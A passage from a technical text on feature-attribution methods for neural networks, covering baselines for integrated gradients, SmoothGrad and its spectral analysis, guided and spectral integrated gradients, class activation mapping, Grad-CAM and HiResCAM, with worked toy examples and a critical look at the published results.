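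They also compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, the plain gradient and random scores on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients came first on 17, but its margins over integrated gradients were small. In a typical case, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. Twelve of the benchmarks replace features with their mean or with values resampled from the data, which is close to how expected gradients already represents missing features.

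### Giving some baselines more weight

Expected gradients gives all data points equal weight as baselines, although some may have predictions far from neutral. As with SHAP values, replacing these baselines with their average may not help. In the two-pixel example, black and white both have an output of 0, but their average, mid-grey, has an output of ¼.

A user can instead keep real data points as baselines and give more weight to those whose predictions are close to neutral. This extends the near-zero rule to models where zero has no special meaning, but someone must still decide which prediction counts as neutral. For a model that estimates a borrower's risk of default, the neutral prediction could be a probability of one half, the average default rate or the lender's cut-off for refusing a loan. These three choices would give quite different explanations for an applicant just above the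 cut-off.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, weight each baseline by a masking test. For each of 5 to 10 baselines, they compute integrated gradients, mask the pixels in order of attribution, and count how many they must mask before the network's score falls to half. Baselines that need fewer masked pixels get more weight. The researchers compared this method with expected gradients on six image classifiers. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the area under the score curve was 24–35% smaller (smaller is better). The overlap between the top pixels and human outlines of the objects was 7–17% higher.

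The deletion result is weak evidence, because the weights already favour baselines that score well when pixels are deleted. The overlap result does not have this problem, but it may penalise a correct attribution if the network uses an object's surroundings, like the leaf under the butterfly. Tran and colleagues also prove that their weighted average has lower variance than expected gradients. The proof assumes that each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its attributions, which a masking score does not guarantee.

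Dropping the worst baselines reportedly cuts computation by 40–50% and barely changes the results. The saving is hard to explain, because the masking score can rate a baseline only after its attributions have been computed. The method also replaces the masked pixels with a neutral value, which is itself a baseline.

### A healthy version of the same scan

In some medical images, the sign of disease is that something is missing. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied manometry recordings, which show the pressure in the oesophagus. Dark areas in these recordings can mean that the normal pressure waves are absent. A black baseline matches those areas, so they get no credit even when they show the disease.

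Geiger and colleagues want a baseline to have a neutral score for the disease, look like a plausible scan, and stay close to the patient's own scan. Such a baseline is a counterfactual, showing how the scan might look if the patient were healthy. They generated these scans in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a short code and rebuilds it. They adjust the code until the classifier classifies the patient as healthy, then rebuild the image. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and removes it again while steering towards healthy examples, without using the classifier.

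They then measured how much of the attribution fell outside the diseased area marked in each scan:

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training scans (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
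| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy versions did best on manometry and brain scans. On chest X-rays their lead was small, and the blurred scan did better than one of them. Using 50 scans of other, healthy people as baselines was clearly worse on manometry and brain scans (82% and 74% outside), so it helps to have a healthy version of the same patient. Subtracting the healthy version from the scan was worse still, at 87–97%.

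Even so, most of the attribution fell outside the marked area in every column. This is a fault if the classifier uses only the marked area, but one of the researchers' own checks casts doubt on that. They took the map from the black baseline and erased everything outside the marks. If only the marked area mattered, removing pixels in the order of this map should have made the prediction fall quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. They concluded that the classifier may use information elsewhere in the scan, or that altered scans confuse it, and stopped treating removal tests as a measure of quality here. If the first explanation is right, the table penalises some attribution that is not an error.

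The theory behind the method has a similar weakness. Geiger and colleagues prove that with a perfect counterfactual, one that differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all the credit goes to those pixels, because every other pixel equals its baseline value and must get zero. Suppose a hospital stamps a label on the X-rays of its sickest patients and the classifier has learned to use the label. If the healthy version keeps the label, the label would get no credit, and the map would show a clean outline of the lung. The approach is therefore more useful to a doctor who wants to know which part of the diseased tissue affected the score than to an auditor looking for shortcuts. It also requires training a model that generates convincing healthy scans.

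### Baselines on the line, and baselines without rules

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw baselines from the straight line between a starting baseline and the input. Integrated gradients from a point a fraction $s$ along the line counts only the gradients beyond $s$. Averaged over all $s$ with equal probability, a gradient at $\alpha$ therefore counts with weight $\alpha$:

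$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. Kamalov and colleagues show that, if the gradients contain random noise, the variance of the attributions falls to a third, and they confirmed this by adding noise to the gradients of three small functions. But the weights also shrink the attributions. For a linear function, the attributions halve while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes larger relative to the attributions.

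The attributions now add up to the output minus the average output along the line, rather than to the change in output from the starting baseline. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a starting baseline of 0, $x$ gets ¼ instead of 1. The gradient is non-zero only in the first half of the line, where the weights are lowest, so some of the saturation problem returns. The user still has to choose the starting baseline, and a pixel that matches it still gets zero.

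Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the near-zero rule altogether. They argue that it works only for classifiers that end in a softmax, where most classes have a probability near zero anyway. Their example is DETR, which draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. Given a black image, it still outputs boxes and class scores, and probably no input brings them all to zero at once. Cui and Fan therefore define the baseline by the input alone. Any image is allowed, and the explanation starts from whatever the network outputs for it. They use black by default because they think it best matches how people and networks process images.

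Their rule makes the comparison explicit and works for outputs that have no natural zero, but it doesn't help choose between baseline images. Cui and Fan judge an explanation by its attribution error, the gap between the total attribution and the change in the output. Completeness holds for every baseline, so this gap is zero for a black image, a white one or a photograph of a microscope, apart from errors in approximating the integral. In the two-pixel example, the attribution error is exactly zero for both the black and white baselines.

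### Reporting the baseline

None of these proposals removes the choice of baseline. Expected gradients replaces the choice of an image with the choice of a dataset, and weighted baselines add the choice of a masking value or a neutral prediction. Counterfactual baselines depend on what a generator produces as a healthy example, and path-sampled baselines depend on a starting point. Some of these choices are easier to defend than a black image, especially where black is a meaningful value, but each still determines what the attributions are relative to.

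Anyone who publishes a map should therefore report the baseline with it. The insurer, for example, could tell its customer that accidents account for 200 of the 300 dollars she pays above the premium of an accident-free driver who covers 10,000 miles a year. For a single baseline image, the report should give the pixel values and the network's output for them, since an all-zero input is black only if the preprocessing leaves black at zero. For a set of baselines, it should state where they came from, how many there were and how they were weighted. Computing the map again with a second reasonable baseline is also useful, because a feature that ranks high in only one of the maps does so partly because of the baseline.

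## SmoothGrad and other ways of reducing noise

Maps from integrated gradients often have the same bright specks as raw gradient maps, even with a well-chosen baseline. Smilkov and colleagues left two explanations open. The network may really rely on the scattered pixels, or the gradient may fluctuate with tiny changes to the input, as it did for the one pixel they tracked.

Their plot of that pixel shows each derivative as a fraction of the largest one in the whole image, so the swings are not just tiny numbers magnified. Ordinary training does not make gradients vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump wherever a unit switches on or off. But the plot covers only one pixel in one photograph and does not rule out the first explanation.

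### Averaging over noisy copies

If the gradient fluctuates, a local average should be more informative than a single value. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, computes the gradient map for each, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

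A function of one input shows what the averaging does. Let $F(x) = 2x + 0.05\sin(100x)$, a steep slope with a fast ripple on top. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.05, but the gradient is $2 + 5\cos(100x)$, which swings between −3 and 7. With many samples, the average gradient at two neighbouring points is:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | At $x = 0$ | At $x = 0.0314$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 7 | −3 |
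| 0.01 | 5.03 | −1.03 |
| 0.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Once the noise spans several ripples, averaging cancels their slopes and leaves only the steep slope. Averaging a finite number of copies leaves some error. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the standard error is 0.5 with 50 copies and 0.25 with 200, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies.

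Smilkov et al. recommend a noise level of 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values. Less noise leaves specks in the saliency map and more blurs the structure of the image, though the best level varies from image to image.

SmoothGrad also softens the jump at a threshold. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with $\sigma = 1$, the average gradient is about 0.50 at both 9.99 and 10.01, where the plain gradient goes from 0 to 1. It helps much less with saturation. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, only 2% of the noisy copies fall where the function still has a slope, so the average is 0.02. The method keeps implementation invariance, and an input that the network ignores still gets an attribution of zero. But it has no baseline and its values do not add up to any change in the output, so it does not satisfy completeness.

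In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad visually. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The advantage was largest for objects on a plain background. Guided backpropagation, otherwise the sharpest method, tended to fail on those images. Display choices affect such comparisons. The researchers showed absolute values for photographs because the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a light background and positive for a light ball on a dark one. They also capped values at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

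Applying the same averaging to integrated gradients and guided backpropagation made their maps look cleaner. Training a network on noisy images also cleaned up its maps, and combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent ones. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### Squares and variances

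Two variants draw the same noisy copies but summarise their gradients differently. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging. Nobody had published it as a method, but it was the default in the public SmoothGrad code at the time, so some people used it while thinking they were using the formula above. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad, because the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

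The variants therefore reward what plain SmoothGrad removes. For three kinds of pixel, with enough noise to span the ripple:

| Pixel's effect on the score | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slope, $2x$ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Slope and ripple, $2x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ | 2 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Ripple only, $0.05\sin(100x)$ | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In a linear model every gradient is constant, so VarGrad gives every feature zero, including the ones that determine the output, which violates sensitivity. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared also lose the sign of the effect. But when Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network, both methods far outperformed a random ranking, while plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single unsmoothed map.

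### What the noise level selects

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the role of noise with Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Here the waves run along a pixel's brightness, and the frequency $\omega$ counts cycles per unit of brightness. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by $2\pi\omega$, so the gradient exaggerates fast ripples. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which almost wipes out fast ripples. SmoothGrad does both:

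$$2\pi\omega \, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This factor is small at very low and very high frequencies and largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$, so SmoothGrad is a band-pass filter. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the frequency that the map emphasises most.

Two pixels can therefore swap places when the noise level changes. Suppose pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the score is $\sin(2x_1) + \sin(10x_2)$. At a mid-grey image, where both pixels are 0, SmoothGrad gives:

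| Noise level | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 10% of the range | 1.96 | 6.07 |
| 20% of the range | 1.85 | 1.35 |

The ranking reverses within the recommended range of noise.

The spectral paper states this reversal as a proposition about SmoothGrad-Squared, but its argument has a gap. The derivation in effect smooths the gradient and then squares it, while the method squares first. Squared gradients cannot cancel when averaged, so at 20% noise the squared version still gives $x_2$ about 50 and $x_1$ about 3.5. The squared version can still reverse the ranking, but it does so because noise brings in gradients from further away. For example, if the second term is $\cos(10x_2)$, the pixel $x_2$ sits exactly at a peak of the score. Its squared gradient is 0 without noise, below the 4 for $x_1$, and about 50 with 20% noise.

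Plain SmoothGrad gives that pixel zero at every noise level, because the slopes on the two sides of the peak cancel. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the more general point that noise symmetric around the image misses every effect that is also symmetric around it. This is a good reason to prefer squared gradients when the question is whether a pixel matters at all.

Two proposed methods spare the user from choosing a noise level. One computes the level that best matches each image, and the other, SpectralLens, averages squared gradients over many levels. On ImageNet, however, the usual 10% level gave a better deletion score (0.157, where lower is better) than either method (0.187 and 0.169, respectively).

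Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, also used spectral analysis to examine whether the specks are noise. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of their ReLU was. On three image datasets, one of them at two resolutions, the plain gradient maps were more speckled when the corner was sharper. The specks therefore come from the function the network has learned, and the plain gradient shows them correctly.

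On this view, SmoothGrad explains a different function, because its average is exactly the gradient of the network's score after Gaussian blurring. The researchers call the resulting difference in fine detail the "explanation gap", and they prefer to train a smoother network, whose plain gradient is already readable. This partly supports the first of the two explanations. A sharp local slope at a pixel is real, but it can have almost no effect on the output, as in the rippled function above.

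### Noise along the integration path

Integrated gradients can be noisy even though it averages many gradients, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* explains why. On the straight line from a black image to a photograph, the gradient is typically about ten times as long as the part of it that points along the line, and only that part affects how the output changes along the line. In one example the output barely changed over the last 70% of the line, while the gradients stayed large. The attributions from that stretch add up to almost nothing, but those of single pixels can still be large, whether positive or negative. Completeness constrains only the total, so checking it does not reveal these errors. Averaging more points would shrink the errors if they were independent, but gradients at different points on the line are correlated, so the errors build up.

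Guided integrated gradients aims to reduce noise by choosing a different integration path. At each step it computes the gradient and, among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients. Pixels with large gradients therefore change last. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel.

A path that moves the features with the smallest gradients first can hide a feature that matters only in combination with another. For example, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2$ has an output of 2 at the input (1, 1). At the baseline (0, 0), the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first, while it has no effect on the output. Then $x_1$ moves with a gradient of 2. The attributions are therefore (2, 0), although setting $x_2$ to 0 would halve the output. Ordinary integrated gradients gives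 (1.5, 0.5).

The same function shows that the method is not additive, and so not linear. The 2021 paper proves completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry for the method, but leaves additivity for further study. Applied to the two terms separately, the method gives (1, 0) for $x_1$ and (0.5, 0.5) for $x_1x_2$, where the gradients tie and both features move together. These add up to (1.5, 0.5), not the (2, 0) it gives for their sum.

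The gains are measured. In one test, the researchers went from a photograph through two random points and back to the same photograph, which should give every pixel zero on average over all possible paths. Over 10,000 such loops, the squared error of guided integrated gradients was about a quarter of the ordinary method's. Another test scored how well each map separated the object from the rest of the image, according to human annotations (0.5 is chance):

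| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, no network | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, free path | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Guided, 20 anchors, with SmoothGrad | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |

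Anchors are points on the straight line that the path must pass through, which keeps it from straying far. On photographs of objects, smoothing integrated gradients did better than changing the path. On retinal images, both smoothing and the path without anchors lowered the score to that of an edge detector, probably because the signs of disease are small and averaging spreads them out.

In a less favourable outside comparison, *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) found that the guided method as published had worse deletion scores than integrated gradients on two of three networks, and that adding SmoothGrad improved both methods on all three. They also point out that nobody has proved which axioms still hold for the combination. One clearly changes, because integrated gradients attributions averaged over noisy copies add up to the average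 output on those copies, rather than the output on the photograph itself, minus the baseline output.

### Paths and weights from 2026

Guided integrated gradients chooses its path by consulting the network. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose theirs from the image alone. They apply singular value decomposition, which splits a grid of numbers into simple layers ordered by size, to the difference between the photograph and the baseline. The path adds the large layers first, which in photographs tend to hold the broad shapes, and the fine detail last. For a 2 × 2 image and a black baseline:

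$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four pixels first rise to 2, then two continue to 3 and the other two fall back to 1. Because the path is not monotone, it can give a pixel a negative attribution even when increasing that pixel never lowers the output. For example, if the output is the product of the two pixels in the top row, the path gives them 3.5 and −0.5, while ordinary integrated gradients gives 1.5 each. The method lets neighbouring layers overlap in time, but even with the recommended overlap the second pixel gets −0.375.

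Kim and colleagues write that their method preserves all the guarantees of integrated gradients, but this example violates non-decreasing positivity. Their proof of symmetry covers only rotations and reflections of the whole image. Two interchangeable pixels with the same value can still get unequal credit, since the layers may take them along different paths. The method keeps completeness, implementation invariance and linearity because its path does not depend on the network.

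The method takes only about 16% more time than integrated gradients. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 67% of cases, compared with 65% for an older method that integrates from a blurred photograph to a sharp one. It also did best in most removal tests. Kim and colleagues claim only that the ordering of layers is optimal for reconstructing the image, which does not make the attributions faithful. In a small trial on text, where the order of the layers has no such meaning, the method came close to integrated gradients only when the overlap was large enough to make the path nearly straight.

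Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, leave the path alone and change how each step's credit is shared out. If the output changes by $\delta f$ in a step, feature $i$ gets the share

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\tau$ a temperature, usually 3. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, and a low one gives almost everything to the largest gradients.

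The shares add up to 1, so completeness holds, but a feature with zero gradient still gets a share. For $F = 2x_1$ with a second, unused input, $x_1$ gets 79% of the credit and the unused input gets 21%, which violates the dummy axiom. Doubling the output to $4x_1$ changes the shares to 99.5% and 0.5%, so linearity fails as well. All shares are positive, so a pixel that lowers the score gets positive credit when the total rises.

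The reported removal scores on six networks were on average 0.44% better than those of the best competing method, a negligible difference. Overlap with object outlines and related measures improved by about 28%, maps were about 55 times more stable when the image changed slightly, and estimated noise fell by several orders of magnitude. But a map that gave every pixel the same share would score almost perfectly on stability and noise. Myana and colleagues found that noise keeps falling as the shares approach equality, and they say that low noise does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The improvement in overlap is harder to dismiss, since a uniform map could not outline an object.

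The last of these methods, SIGMA, has no chosen baseline. In *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026) start at the photograph. At each step they make two copies of the current image, one with every pixel shifted up or down at random and the other with the opposite shifts. They compare the network's outputs for the two copies and move the image in the direction that lowers the predicted class's probability, stopping when the probability is below 1%. They scale the gradient map at each step so that it adds up to the drop in probability, then sum the maps. The final map is an average over seven random paths, and the spread between paths gives a standard error for every pixel.

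The attributions add up to the change in probability between the photograph and the end of the path, so an end point that nobody chose replaces the baseline. The method does not satisfy linearity, because the path depends on the network. The scaling can also inflate noise. If two pixels have gradients of 3 and −2.9 in a step where the probability falls by 0.2, they get attributions of 6 and −5.8, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

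SIGMA's results are mixed. The researchers tested it on ImageNet by revealing the highest-ranked regions first and scoring the results from 0 to 1. It led by 0.01 to 0.04 on three networks and trailed integrated gradients by 0.01 on the fourth. It located forbidden objects in baggage X-rays slightly better than the guided method. On lung scans, Henry and colleagues found that its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the marked nodule 58% of the time, compared with 94% for ordinary integrated gradients.

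## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps are noisiest at the pixel level, where the gradient has passed back through every layer of the network. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM stop at the last convolutional layer and score the cells of its coarse grid. Their maps are smooth and usually differ clearly between classes, but they show only roughly where the evidence lies. Both methods also assume that each cell represents the part of the image at the same position.

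### Why the last convolutional layer

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and filters in late layers respond to parts of objects, such as ears or wheels. Many classifiers then have fully connected layers, where every neuron combines all the positions, so the layout of the image is lost. The last convolutional layer is therefore the latest point at which these networks represent both object parts and their positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues gave this reason for using that layer in *Grad-CAM*. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, this layer's feature maps have 14 by 14 cells.

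### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied networks that have no fully connected layers between the last convolutional layer and the final linear layer. Global average pooling takes their place, replacing each feature map with its average. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

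$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Both sums are finite, so their order can change:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The inner sum $M_c(i,j)$ is the class activation map. Its average over the grid is the logit, so each cell's value shows how much that cell raises or lowers the score.

As an example, a network might have two feature maps of three cells each, one for striped fur and one for a flat muzzle. The weights for "tiger cat" are 1.5 on the fur map and −1 on the muzzle map, and those for "boxer" are −0.5 and 4.

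| | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur feature map | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Muzzle feature map | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Class activation map for "tiger cat" | 9 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Class activation map for "boxer" | −3 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The averages in the last two rows are the two logits. The map for "tiger cat" highlights the left cell and the map for "boxer" the right one, although both are computed from the same feature maps.

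A program enlarges the map to the size of the image and lays it on top. This assumes that positions in the map match positions in the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls that assumption "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks do roughly preserve position. Each cell responds to a patch of the image, its receptive field, which after many layers can be much larger than the area the cell covers in the enlarged map.

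Changing a network to the required architecture can also reduce its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from three existing networks, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained them further on ImageNet. Top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

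Networks built for class activation mapping could locate objects even though they were trained without bounding boxes. On the ImageNet test set, their top-5 localization error was 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the raw gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes reduced the error to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. Zhou and colleagues also tried max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map. It classified about as well but located objects less accurately. They argue that average pooling encourages the network to find the whole object because every part of the object raises the average, while only the strongest part affects the maximum.

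The processed map loses some of these properties. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that class activation mapping violates implementation invariance, sensitivity and completeness. For example, adding 3 to every cell of every class's map leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the "tiger cat" map from (9, 0, −3) to (12, 3, 0). After negative values are set to zero and each map is divided by its maximum, the middle cell is 0 in the first map and 0.25 in the second. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 removes this difference, but then the lowest cell always gets zero, whatever its effect. The raw map adds up to the logit, apart from the constant factor and the bias, so completeness fails because of the later processing and because the map is used to explain a probability instead of a logit.

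### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM replaces the weights of the final layer with gradients, so it works on any network with convolutional layers and a differentiable output, without retraining. It has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$ in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradient over all positions of each feature map, which gives the feature map a single weight:

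$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Apply a ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, and scale it to run from 0 to 1.

On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same map as class activation mapping. The gradient of the logit with respect to each activation in feature map $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, so the average is also $w_k^c / Z$. In the example, the weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −1/3, and the weighted sum is (3, 0, −1). This is the class activation map divided by 3, and the final scaling removes that factor.

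The ReLU keeps only the cells that favour the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other objects, and found that maps without the ReLU sometimes spread beyond the class and located objects less accurately. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows which regions count against the class. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 1), which marks the muzzle as the region whose removal would make the network more confident in "tiger cat".

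Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than classes, and the Grad-CAM paper applies it to a system that answers questions about images. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

A 14 by 14 grid can show where the cat is but not which details led the network to classify it as a tiger cat. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, with the map from guided backpropagation. This removes the dog and keeps the stripes and pointed ears that guided backpropagation highlights. However, the outlines from guided backpropagation come largely from the image. Guided Grad-CAM shares this weakness, and it failed a later randomization test that plain Grad-CAM passed.

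### How well the maps locate objects

Selvaraju and colleagues compared localization on ImageNet by keeping the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right.

| Method on VGG-16 | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error |
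|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| Class activation mapping, modified network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 12.20% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 10.89% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the raw gradient. It also beat class activation mapping by 0.69 points on the top-1 measure, but this is weaker evidence of better maps, because the network modified for class activation mapping classified 3 points worse, and a wrong class counts as a localization error. On the top-5 measure, class activation mapping was better by 1.27 points despite its worse classification. Grad-CAM's practical advantage is that it does not require changing the network.

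Grad-CAM also did better in a pointing test, succeeding in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method, contrastive marginal winning probability. To succeed, the map's highest point had to fall on the named object or, if the object was absent, the map had to be weak.

### Tests with people and with occlusion

The researchers then tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. They chose photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made a map for one of the two, and asked 43 online workers which object it depicted. There were 90 pairs of image and class, with nine ratings for each map. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Multiplying the deconvolutional network's map by the Grad-CAM map raised its score from 53.33% to 61.23%. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the best maps were only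 about 11 percentage points better than chance.

In another study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. The workers saw a map from each network and rated which seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly better. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so the workers preferred VGG-16 in both cases, and adding Grad-CAM raised the average by only 0.27. Since maps from guided backpropagation hardly depend on the class, the preference may partly reflect how clean the pictures looked.

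Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness on 2,510 images by covering one patch of each image at a time, recording the change in the score, and comparing the results with each attribution map. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.208 for class activation mapping, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. The comparison supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, but a correlation of about 0.25 means that its map poorly predicted the effect of covering a patch. The low correlation could reflect flaws in the map or in the test, because covering a patch can also confuse the network.

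### The nurses and the airliner

Grad-CAM was more clearly useful in finding a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Counting the men and women would also have revealed the imbalance, but the maps gave evidence that the network had learned to use it.

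The Grad-CAM paper's adversarial example is harder to interpret. The researchers made changes too small for a person to notice to a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals, and the researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

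This is useful for finding the dog, but not for explaining why the network failed. The logit for "boxer" was now about 46 below the logit for "airliner", and scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 hides how weak the evidence for a class has become. A map for "airliner" would address the failure more directly, but the published example shows maps only for the two animals.

### What averaging the gradient hides

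Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, although the network may use different parts of the map differently. Suppose a feature map has activations (1, 3) at two positions, and the gradients there are (3, −1). This can happen when a fully connected layer follows the convolutions, because it has a separate weight for every position. If the layer is linear, the first position adds 3 to the score and the second subtracts 3. Grad-CAM weights the whole map by the average gradient, which is 1, so it gives (1, 3) and marks the second position as the stronger evidence for the class.

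In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM gives (3, −3) in the example, which are the two places' actual effects on the score. Draelos and Carin proved that its maps show the actual effects for any network with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. The gradient then equals that layer's weights, so the products of gradient and activation are the terms the network adds up to compute the score.

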